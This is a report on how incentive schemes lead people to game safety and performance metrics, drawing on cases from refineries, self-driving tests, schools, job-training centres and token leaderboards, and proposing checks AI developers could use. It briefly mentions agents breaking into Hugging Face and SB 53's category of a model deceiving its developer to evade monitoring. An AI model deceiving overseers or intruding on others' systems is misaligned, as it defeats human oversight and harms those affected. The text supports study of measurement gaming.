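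Workers' reasons for not reporting injuries included fear, the time reporting takes and the belief that injuries are part of the job. In the study of 1,020 carpentry apprentices, discipline for injured workers was associated with less reporting, but rewards for avoiding injury were not. This is one survey of one trade and cannot show cause and effect. It suggests, however, that an AI developer should worry at least as much about how managers treat people who report incidents as about the bonus formula, because an engineer who expects blame has a reason to stay silent even on a fixed salary.

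### Comparing minor injuries with deaths

A sore wrist is much easier to leave unreported than a death. One study in Kyung and colleagues' review found that reporting rose with severity among Michigan workers whose doctors had identified work-related pain in the back, wrists, hands or shoulders. Overall, 68% of these workers had not filed a compensation claim, compared with 45% of those who had lost time at work and 27% of those who had missed more than seven days in a row.

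Auditors can use this difference to check a record. A factory might have 1,000 minor injuries and two deaths a year, with workers reporting 40% of the minor injuries. It would then record 400 minor injuries, a ratio of five deaths per 1,000 recorded minor injuries. If a new bonus halved the reporting rate, the factory would record 200 minor injuries and still have two deaths, so the ratio would double to ten per 1,000. A real improvement in safety would normally reduce both minor injuries and deaths.

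The check works poorly at a single site because deaths are too rare. A factory that averages two deaths a year will, by chance, have four or more in about one year out of seven. The check works better across a whole industry or over many years.

AI developers seldom have deaths to count, but they could make a similar comparison with incidents that outsiders discover, through a lawsuit, a news report or another company's security team. If the internal log shows fewer minor incidents over time while outsiders find as many as before, the log is probably missing more than it used to.

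Deaths and minor injuries can also diverge when every report is honest, because they often have different causes.

### The Texas City refinery

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. According to GAO, the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. An independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

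That panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded in its January 2007 report that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, came to a similar view later that year.

The explosion happened after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Gloves and handrails prevent many ordinary injuries, but they cannot stop a tower from overflowing. The refinery's injury rate could therefore have fallen, even with every injury recorded, while the danger of an explosion grew. An AI developer could make the same mistake by taking a low count of offensive answers from its chatbot as a sign that its agents will not break into other companies' computers.

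The Chemical Safety Board also found that counts of completed work at Texas City were unreliable because staff ticked off safety procedures as complete without meeting the requirements. Neither investigation showed that the bonuses caused the explosion, but the refinery was rewarding a number that contained little information about its greatest hazard.

### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still paid its executives a safety bonus for the year, using a formula disclosed in its *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report.

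Safety determined a quarter of the annual bonus, split equally between two measures. The recordable incident rate was the number of deaths, injuries and illnesses needing more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. The potential severity rate was the total number of points for all incidents per 200,000 hours worked, with each incident scored on how bad it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death.

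Meeting a target paid 100%, beating it by 10% paid 150%, and beating it by 20% paid 200%. Missing it by 10% paid 75%, missing it by 20% paid 50%, and missing it by more than 20% paid nothing. Results between these points paid proportionate amounts.

| Measure | Target | Result | Payout by formula | Payout after the board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable incident rate | 0.73 | 0.74 | 95.2% | 0% |
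| Potential severity rate | 38.0 | 35.4 | 134.8% | 134.8% |
| Safety part of the bonus | | | 115% | 67.4% |

Under the formula alone, the executives would have received more than their target payout for safety. The board's pay committee cut the payout for the recordable incident rate to zero because of the deaths, as the chief executive had recommended. It left the severity payout unchanged.

The disaster had little effect on Transocean's safety rates because of how they are calculated. Transocean's workforce worked 40.4 million hours that year, so a rate of 0.74 represents about 150 recordable cases. Each of the nine deaths counts as one case, the same as a cut that needs stitches. The severity rate gives more weight to a death, but at 30 points each, nine deaths would make up only 270 of the year's 7,133 points, or less than 4%. Another 17 deaths would have raised the severity rate by about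 2.5, leaving it just within the target.

The measure also relied on managers with an interest in the result. They assigned severity values to incidents on the rigs they were responsible for, using a calculator that took inputs such as the weight of a dropped object and the height it fell from. The company reviewed their decisions, and nothing in the filing suggests that the managers cheated.

A change of definition can make an improvement look like a deterioration. In 2009, Transocean stopped taking mitigating factors into account when it scored severity. Under the new method, its rate fell from 43.5 in 2008 to 41.5 in 2009, but the published rate rose from 34.0 to 41.5 because the 2008 figure used the old method.

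Between 2008 and 2010, the recordable incident rate fell from 0.86 to 0.77 and then 0.74, while employee deaths rose from two to four and then nine. This pattern should prompt an auditor to ask about under-reporting. But all nine deaths in 2010 came from the explosion, so the injury rate could equally have been accurate and had little to do with the risk of a blowout.

Transocean told its shareholders that by these standards it had recorded "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Fortune (2011) called the claim ludicrous and reported that five top executives had received $898,282 in bonuses, a quarter of it explicitly tied to safety. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pressed Transocean to disclose how the Deepwater Horizon's severity rate compared with those of its roughly 130 other rigs. Rates across the fleet ranged from zero to 677.7, and an average over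 that many rigs can look excellent even if one of them exploded that year.

### Self-driving cars and the disengagement count

California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurred when the car left autonomous mode because its technology had failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) notes that the state did not define "immediate" or "safe operation", so each company had to decide for itself which interventions counted. Claims Journal (2020) described the self-reported figures as the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States.

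Reported disengagement rates varied widely between companies. Waymo (2019) announced one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018, half its previous rate. Uber reported 70,165 disengagements in 26,899 miles that year, or 2.6 per mile, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. Uber's rate was nearly 29,000 times Waymo's. Waymo's cars were surely better, but a gap that large suggests the companies were also counting different things.

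Robbie Miller, a former manager in Uber's self-driving unit, accused companies of using "absurd definitions" to remove thousands of safety-related disengagements from their figures. He adds in The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019) that this makes companies that report honestly look worse. Miller had seen how the industry counted disengagements, but he had also left Uber after raising concerns there and was hardly neutral.

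A company could also lower its rate without changing any definition, for example by driving more miles on quiet roads. The law firm Fenwick criticised this incentive. Lin and colleagues note that the reports left out driving on private roads and in other states, so a company could do its hardest testing there. The rate could also fall without the company trying to lower it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that drivers may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if the car has not improved.

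A trend in disengagement rates may mean little. Apple reported 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018. VentureBeat reported that Apple's cars had 64 disengagements in 7,544 miles in 2019, or about 8.5 per 1,000 miles, a fall of 99%. The cars also drove less than a tenth as far as in 2018. A change in what Apple counted or where it tested is a much more likely explanation than a hundredfold improvement in driving.

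Waymo promoted its own falling rate in 2019, but Fenwick quotes the company as later saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

Crashes are harder than disengagements to leave out of a count by defining them narrowly. Miller calculated that test cars had 4.3 injury crashes per million miles, according to Streetsblog California (2019), and argued that they crashed more often than ordinary drivers in the same areas, despite having a trained person on board to prevent crashes. Companies thus presented their disengagement rates as progress while their cars had a poor crash record, although it isn't clear how much of the difference in crash rates was due to the roads the cars used.

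In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that replaced disengagement reports, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It had published reports for the year to November 2025 in February. Companies must instead report system failures, hard braking and cases in which a vehicle gets stuck, along with the miles they drive. Some of the requirements take effect in stages.

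The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The reports included routine and precautionary interventions, so a cautious test driver made a company's safety record look worse. The new count of system failures includes only driver takeovers caused by a malfunction or loss of performance that prevents the car from driving reliably.

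The new measure, which companies in the industry had asked for, removes the penalty for caution but lets companies reclassify interventions. After each one, the company decides whether the system failed or the driver was just being careful. Hard braking is less open to dispute because sensors can record it, but a company could reduce it by making its cars brake less readily, which would be dangerous if someone stepped into the road.

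### Uber before the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had disabled the software's ability to brake hard in an emergency. They had also switched off the emergency braking that the manufacturer, Volvo, had built into the car.

Business Insider investigated the unit later that year, interviewing seven current and former employees and reading internal documents. Managers wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth demonstration ride. In a November 2017 product document, engineers were asked to devise measures of riders' experience and were allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off emergency manoeuvres.

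The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave a safety reason. They wrote that sudden braking or swerving could cause accidents and that the human operator should handle emergencies. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

Several people also told Business Insider that bonuses rewarded some staff for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. One former engineer blamed the bonus structure for all the bad behaviour in the unit. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had since ended them.

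In a safety report after the crash, Uber acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The unit had judged its cars partly by how far they drove without human help, so employees could feel pressure not to take control when they should. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because it was against the company's interest.

That pressure does not seem to explain what the operator did in Tempe, because someone who is not watching the road is not deciding whether to intervene. According to Business Insider, the operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up just as the car hit Herzberg. Uber's effort to log more miles may have mattered more. The company had recently cut the crew from two people to one, which let it log more miles without doubling its staff but left the operator without a colleague who might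 have noticed the distraction.

The operator had also received a bonus for the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, according to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. These criteria did not reward operators for avoiding disengagements, and assessing them evidently relied on judgment. The unit had no formal safety plan at the time. The NTSB concluded that an "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash, METRO Magazine reported.

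Uber's case is therefore good evidence that a company can adopt a progress measure that discourages staff from acting safely, but there is only weak evidence that this measure, or anyone's bonus, caused Herzberg's death.

### Incident reports under California and New York law

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required some AI developers to report serious incidents to the state. The legal definition makes it harder to reclassify incidents, because a manager cannot change it after a bad quarter and a developer that breaks the law risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the definition is narrow, and the developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets it.

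SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
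- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable under the first heading unless somebody gets hurt. The fourth heading doesn't require an injury, but the developer has to judge whether the model was being deceptive, what the test was designed to provoke and how much the risk increased. Nobody has reported an injury from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so a similar event would probably be reportable only if it met the conditions for deception, and careful lawyers could disagree about whether it did.

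The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so the same event involving a smaller model would not count.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Short deadlines make it harder to move an incident into a later reporting period, but they also force developers to classify events before they understand them.

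Governor Kathy Hochul's office, announcing the New York law in December 2025, said the 72 hours for reporting an incident start when a developer determines that one has occurred. If only a formal determination counts, a developer can gain time by investigating slowly. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also starting the 72 hours when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

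*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how to sort incident information as one of the choices California still has to make. It also urges the state to make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. A wider definition of an incident would capture more near misses but give developers more borderline cases to argue about.

Reportable incidents would make a poor basis for bonuses. Most developers will probably have none in most years, so the bonus would pay out almost automatically. When an incident did occur, the people deciding whether to report it could lose money by reporting it.

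### The case for counting all the same

A biased count can still show a trend if the bias stays the same. A team that always detects half its incidents will record 50 when there are 100 and 40 when there are 80, so the recorded fall of 20% is correct. The company would need to check that detection had not changed, for example by having someone outside the team search a sample of conversations each year.

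Comparing self-driving cars' crash rates with those of human drivers is a better way to measure safety than counting disengagements, because it measures actual harm and accounts for distance driven. Waymo's researchers compared crashes over more than 220 million driverless miles with those of human drivers and found 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in four cities.

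Driverless-car companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules, so IIHS researchers read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared only that group with human drivers' crashes in police records. Staff at an AI developer could similarly reclassify each year's incidents under a single severity rule before comparing the totals.

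Even so, Axios reports that IIHS does not consider current crash data good enough for continuous monitoring. Serious crashes are rare, and Lin and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in their rate. AI developers face the same difficulty with catastrophic incidents. They cannot wait for enough of these to happen, so they have to learn from minor incidents and near misses, which staff can most easily leave unreported.

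This is a reason to make reporting easy and safe. Some employers reward reporting directly. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists OSHA's examples, which include modest rewards for suggesting safety improvements. Such rewards may bring in trivial suggestions, but a manager can discard those, whereas nobody can investigate an incident that was never reported. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, recommends a thorough investigation of any department that reports too many cases or too few. An AI developer that followed this advice would check a team's monitoring after a quarter with no incidents before praising the team.

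## What thresholds, deadlines and rankings do to measured performance

A bonus formula determines who has a reason to game an indicator, and when. A threshold gives the strongest motive to people who fall just short of it, while a deadline makes the last days of a period matter more than the rest. In a ranking, almost anyone can gain by moving up a place.

Most of the evidence comes from schools, hospitals, sales forces and job-training centres. Some AI developers have ranked staff by how much they used AI tools, and staff then gamed that measure, but it was not a measure of safety.

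### A bonus with a cut-off

Suppose the imagined company tightens its rule for the next release. It now draws 1,000 attacks and pays each team member $20,000 if the attack success rate is 2% or lower, and nothing otherwise. The team gets the bonus if 20 attacks succeed, but not if 21 do (2.1%).

Suppose each member of a team earns a $20,000 bonus if no more than 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed. If 21 succeed, finding an excuse to discard one is worth $20,000 to each member. If 10 succeed, the team already has the bonus and gains nothing from a lower score. If 50 succeed, the team would have to discard 30 of them, and somebody would probably notice.

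The company could instead use a payment that changes gradually, such as $1,000 for each successful attack below 40. This also pays $20,000 at 2%, but the 21st attack costs each member only $1,000.

How much a team games its results depends on the effort, risk and bad conscience involved. Suppose that, for each member, hiding *a* successful attacks has a cost equivalent to $250 × *a*². Under the threshold, hiding up to eight attacks is worthwhile if that secures the bonus, which exceeds the $16,000 cost of hiding eight but not the $20,250 cost of hiding nine. Under the smooth payment, the team hides two, because hiding a third would bring in $1,000 but add $1,250 to the cost.

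| Honest result | Reported under the threshold | Reported under the smooth payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The threshold makes a chatbot with a true result of 2.8% look much safer than one with 2.9%. The smooth payment still allows gaming and even gives the team at 1% a reason to hide two attacks, but it keeps the results in the right order. If the company knew what gaming cost the team, it could add back the 0.2 points, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

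A threshold also rewards honest work less reliably than last-minute gaming. If the team expects 20 attacks to succeed in the test, work that lowers the expected number to 19 raises its chance of the bonus by about nine percentage points, which is worth roughly $1,800 to each member. If it expects 50, lowering that number by one is worth almost nothing. Once the test is over and 21 attacks have succeeded, removing one from the count is worth the full $20,000 to each member.

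### Cheating on school tests in Chicago

In 1996 the Chicago public schools attached consequences to a test previously used mainly to inform teachers and parents. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. If the school did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The district also began to hold back pupils in some grades who scored below a minimum.

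Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by teachers and administrators on this test. They had pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. They did not have the answer sheets, so they could not look for rubbed-out answers.

Their method looks for two signs in the same class. One is a large gain in scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, since pupils cannot keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain against those of other classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated:

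score = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 0.95² + 0.90², or about 1.71, while a class at the 50th percentile both years scores 0.5.

The other sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. For example, many pupils in a class may give identical answers to a block of consecutive questions, or get hard questions right while missing easy ones.

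Large swings in a class's scores and suspicious answers can each have an innocent cause. The two were only weakly related across most classes, but large swings were much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating, which they estimated affected between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes a year, depending on how unusual a class had to be to count.

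In spring 2002 the district let them check the method. It retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the ordinary test, under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous year, in the test's standard units.

| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
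| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The suspected classes lost more than half their reading gains, while classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept almost all of theirs. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish cheating from good teaching.

After the 1996 reforms, cheating also rose in weak classes, where schools were at risk of probation and pupils at risk of being held back. The strictest definition of cheating flagged 1.1% of class tests overall. By that definition, the rate in classes one standard deviation below average rose by 0.43 percentage points under one policy and 0.65 under the other. The rate did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above average. Teachers were most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who could reach the national norm with a few more correct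 answers.

These incentives were fairly mild. The district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period, and the rule on holding pupils back did not affect teachers' pay. Opportunity mattered too, since teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat.

The estimate of 3.4% to 5.6% is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered answers to imitate cheating, their method caught only 4% of cases in which they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, and fewer than 60% of cases in which they corrected six answers for half the class. It also cannot detect subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

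### Job-training centres and the date that counts

Deadlines let people improve a result by choosing when to count it. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how this happened repeatedly in an American federal job-training programme for poor people.

The programme judged its local centres partly by how many trainees had jobs when the centre closed their cases. Centres that beat their standard for the year received a modest budget increase. Centres could choose the closing date, and some kept unsuccessful trainees' cases open for two or three years after the last contact. Under a law passed in 1982, the Department of Labor required centres to close a case after 90 days without training.

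Staff closed a trainee's case at once if the trainee had a job, and otherwise waited until the trainee found one or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke's 2004 study, which they summarise in *Measuring Government Performance*, estimated that this practice raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%, an increase that did not require any more trainees to find work.

Waiting also meant that each centre ended the year with unemployed trainees whose cases it could close immediately or carry over. A centre with a standard of 64% might, for example, have closed 200 cases already and have 30 unemployed trainees whose cases are still open.

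| Employed among the 200 | Rate so far | What maximises the centre's awards |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75% | Close all 30 cases, since the rate will still be 65.2% |
| 140 | 70% | Close 18, which brings the rate to 64.2%, and carry 12 over |
| 120 | 60% | Close all 30, because this year's award is already lost |

Much as this reasoning predicts, centres closed unemployed trainees' cases sooner at the end of the year if the centres were doing either very well or poorly against the standard.

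Courty and Marschke also found signs that manipulating dates did real harm, which the department could not have undone by discounting the centres' results. Trainees' earnings rose less at the centres that manipulated dates most. They also rose less for people trained in June, the last month of the programme's year, when centres were more likely to cut training short. Courty and Marschke infer that managing the figures took time away from training. Poor management could explain the difference between centres, but it less easily explains the smaller gains in June. The data come from an evaluation at 16 of the programme's more than 620 centres.

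In 1990 the department began to measure employment over the three months after a case closed. In 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed administrators about the change. Nine of the 11 who answered these questions said case managers now kept track of former trainees until the three months ended. Some centres offered childcare or clothing allowances during that time, or pressed employers to keep people on. All the administrators said contact stopped after the third month.

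Some of this help may have been useful, since childcare can keep a parent in work. But centres ended it when the measurement ended, even if the trainee still needed it. Each new rule closed one loophole and gave staff a reason to look for another. The department usually took years to respond.

### Discounts at the end of the quarter

A deadline has a stronger effect if the rate of pay also rises with the total for the period. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied this at a large software company. According to *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013), a typical software salesperson earns a quarterly commission of 2% on sales of $100,000, 5% on $500,000 and 8% on $1 million, up to 25% on $8 million. If the rate applies to all of the quarter's sales, two $500,000 deals earn $50,000 in commission when they close in different quarters and $80,000 when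 they close in the same quarter.

Customers may want something in return for signing on the salesperson's preferred date. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes Larkin's study of nearly 8,000 deals, averaging about $350,000, by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated the extra discount the salesperson gave to get the timing right. Salespeople cut prices significantly when they had a financial reason to close in a particular quarter, which cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

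This was only one company, and the loss does not prove that its scheme was a mistake. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, notes that the scheme might make salespeople work hard enough to cover the cost. He also suspects that experienced salespeople would see any replacement as an attempt to cut their pay.

Similar patterns appear across manufacturing. Companies end their financial years in different months, so a researcher can separate the effect of year-end bonuses from seasonal effects such as Christmas. *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, Oyer's working paper behind a 1998 article, found that manufacturers' sales were higher at the end of their financial year, and lower at the start, than in the middle. Prices in many industries fell towards the end of the financial year, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern.

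Company-wide sales figures cannot show whether staff moved orders between years or worked harder as the deadline approached. The marketing researcher Steenburgh found that lump-sum bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder. A jump before a deadline therefore justifies investigation but does not prove gaming.

Managers with their own targets can also change the targets of the people below them. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, used pay data from 244 companies to study sales managers close to a quota. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13% to 15% of such decisions. At an AI developer, a manager who needed one more team to pass a safety target could similarly relax that team's target, without anyone on the team having to alter the data.

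### Choosing easier patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards showing how the patients of particular hospitals and surgeons fared after heart bypass surgery. The cards could damage a provider's reputation, which the provider could protect by avoiding very ill patients.

A surgeon who operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk has an expected death rate of 2.8%. Turning away the 20 sickest patients lowers it to 1%, though the surgeon is no more skilful. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are weakens the incentive to do this, but a surgeon may know things about a patient's condition that the records leave out.

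*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined the effects of the report cards using national data on elderly patients at risk of heart surgery. Providers in the two states selected their patients, and the average patient who had surgery was less ill than before. One benefit of the cards, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them.

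Dranove and colleagues found that the cards led to higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients, and concluded that they did more harm than good in the short run. The study does not settle the long-run effect, since patients could gain later if the cards pushed weak hospitals to improve.

Selecting easy cases is not always harmful. Critics of the job-training programme feared that its centres would enrol the people most likely to find work anyway, and some studies found that managers did prefer them. Courty and Marschke point out that this preference does harm only if those people gain less from training than the people turned away, which is much harder to show than the preference itself.

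An AI developer's staff may have similar choices. For example, a safety team that can choose which products its results cover can measure the simple ones and leave out the difficult ones.

### Targets that worked despite gaming

Targets in the English National Health Service (NHS) led to both gaming and real improvement. In the early 2000s the government published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, and managers of organisations that failed could lose their jobs.

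Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that recorded response times at some services clustered just below eight minutes, and that inspectors found some services had altered their recorded times. Hospitals had a four-hour limit for patients in emergency departments, and some hospitals left patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within the limit.

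Waits for planned hospital treatment nevertheless became shorter. Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which did not use the same combination of targets and penalties, and found that long waits fell further in England. In later work they found no sign that English hospitals had done this by neglecting care that was monitored less closely or by sending patients home in worse health.

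Both accounts can be true, since some managers can falsify or distort their figures while many others treat patients sooner. The comparison with Scotland concerns planned treatment, so it does not show that ambulances really became faster.

The outcomes may differ partly because the targets measured different things. A shorter wait for an operation is itself valuable to the patient, but having a job on the day a training centre closes a case is only weak evidence of higher earnings in later years. It also matters how easily staff can improve the number without doing the work. Training centres gained 11 points by choosing when to close cases, whereas the NHS could hardly have shortened waits nationwide without treating many people sooner.

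The changes in Chicago's schools were similarly mixed. A later study by Jacob, cited by Courty and Marschke, found that reading and maths scores rose sharply after the 1996 reforms. But teachers also placed more pupils in special education and gave less attention to science and social studies.

By these standards, the imagined team's attack success rate is a risky target. Users gain only if the chatbot also resists attacks outside the pool, and the team can lower the rate without achieving that. Meeting a target for how quickly staff fix confirmed weaknesses would be more valuable in itself, provided somebody checked the fixes.

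### Ranking staff by how much AI they use

Unlike a fixed target, a ranking can protect teams from bad luck they all share. If a new attack method makes every team's chatbot less safe, the order of the teams may not change, in which case nobody loses a bonus because of it. But a team that inflates its score also pushes honest teams down the ranking, which gives them a reason to inflate theirs. A team also can't safely stop trying to raise its score unless it is far ahead.

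In 2026 several large technology companies ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write, which companies count to measure use. The rankings gave a rare public example of staff gaming a number inside companies that develop AI.

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays a Financial Times report. Some employees ran MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, on unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts.

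Amazon said that employees' AI usage totals did not count in performance reviews. Maruccia writes in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers* that company policy also told managers not to consider AI use when assessing employees. But employees told the Financial Times that managers looked at the figures anyway. 404 Media reported that Amazon later closed the leaderboard and that the company said it had achieved its purpose. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

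A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by AI token use. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Some staff had left AI agents running for hours. The employee took the leaderboard down after the figures became public, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal, according to Fortune (2026).

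Meta had told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and its new review system offered top performers bonuses of 200% or more. An employee could reasonably have thought that a low total on Meta's leaderboard would look bad, although nothing in these reports shows that a place on it affected anyone's pay.

Microsoft has had a similar leaderboard since January 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that some very senior engineers who had previously written little code were among the top five users, and that vice-presidents who often spent most of the day in meetings were in the top 20. They may just have been experimenting with the new tools. However, one Microsoft engineer admitted to inflating token use.

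Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people inflated their totals. But the accounts show that staff sometimes game a number that has no official role in their reviews if they believe managers are watching it. An AI developer that circulated a ranking of teams by safety score could have the same problem, even if it promised the ranking would not affect pay.

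The effect of heavy token use on productivity is disputed. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive. By late July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reported that workplaces were seeing costs rise without a similar increase in productivity.

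The rankings measured use, not safety, but they could have affected safety indirectly. MeshClaw agents can trigger the release of new code and sort employees' email, and one Amazon employee told the Financial Times that "the default security posture terrifies me". Any employee who ran such agents only to climb the leaderboard took a security risk for no useful result.

### Statistical signs an AI developer could check

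Several of these studies found gaming in records that the organisations already kept. An AI developer could apply similar checks to its safety indicators.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What a developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Results pile up just inside a limit | English ambulance response times | Whether many incidents have a severity rating just below the level that counts |
| Activity jumps before a deadline | Manufacturers' sales, job-training centres | The dates on which staff close reviews and red-team findings |
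| Gains vanish on a supervised retest | Chicago schools | The chatbot's score on a held-out test run by another group |
| Answers form an unlikely pattern | Chicago schools | Whether the chatbot resists hard attacks in the pool but gives way to easy ones outside it |
| Cases become easier | Heart surgery report cards | How last year's chatbot performs on this year's prompts |
| The real outcome does not follow the measure | Job-training centres | Whether teams with better scores have fewer incidents discovered by outsiders |

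The first check needs many results. A team that releases four models a year produces four scores, too few to show whether scores cluster below 2%. The same company might have thousands of incident ratings and review dates, where a cluster would be much easier to see.

Clusters can also result from honest effort. Courty and Marschke cite a study in which university students' results clustered slightly above grade boundaries, apparently because students near a boundary adjusted how hard they worked. If a developer allows 30 days to fix a weakness, many honest fixes will arrive on days 28 to 30. The developer could compare how often weaknesses reappear after these fixes and after earlier ones. If the late fixes fail much more often, staff may be closing items just to meet the deadline.

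Timing would be easier to study if teams had different deadlines. If one team's year ends in March and another's in September, a company-wide product launch is unlikely to explain a jump in closed findings around each team's own deadline. Oyer applied the same reasoning to manufacturers.

The retest is the most useful of these checks for safety scores because it directly tests whether an improvement is real and works even with a single team. It would also expose a score that the team had chosen as the best of several runs. It would not help with incident counts, since nobody can repeat a quarter. Those need an outside comparison, like the one between minor injuries and deaths.

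Even a good statistical check will flag some honest results. Suppose teams game 50 out of 1,000 results, and a check catches half of these but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 25 gamed results and 19 honest ones, so more than 40% of the flagged results will be honest. Chicago's school district retested suspicious classes before it began disciplinary action against teachers, principals and other staff. An AI developer could retest more easily, because it can keep an exact copy of the chatbot and test it again months later, whereas pupils will have learned or forgotten things by then.

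## How discretionary assessment can correct for gaming

A statistical check can flag a suspicious score, but somebody still has to decide how the flag should affect the team's pay. If a formula promises a bonus for a rate of 2% or lower, the company owes the bonus even when it doubts the rate. Discretionary assessment lets the company take those doubts into account when it decides the bonus.

### One review, done twice

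Suppose the team maintains a pool of 10,000 attack prompts. The company draws 1,000 of them to test this year's chatbot, and 18 succeed, a rate of 1.8%. That is within the 2% threshold, so under the formula every member gets $20,000 without further review.

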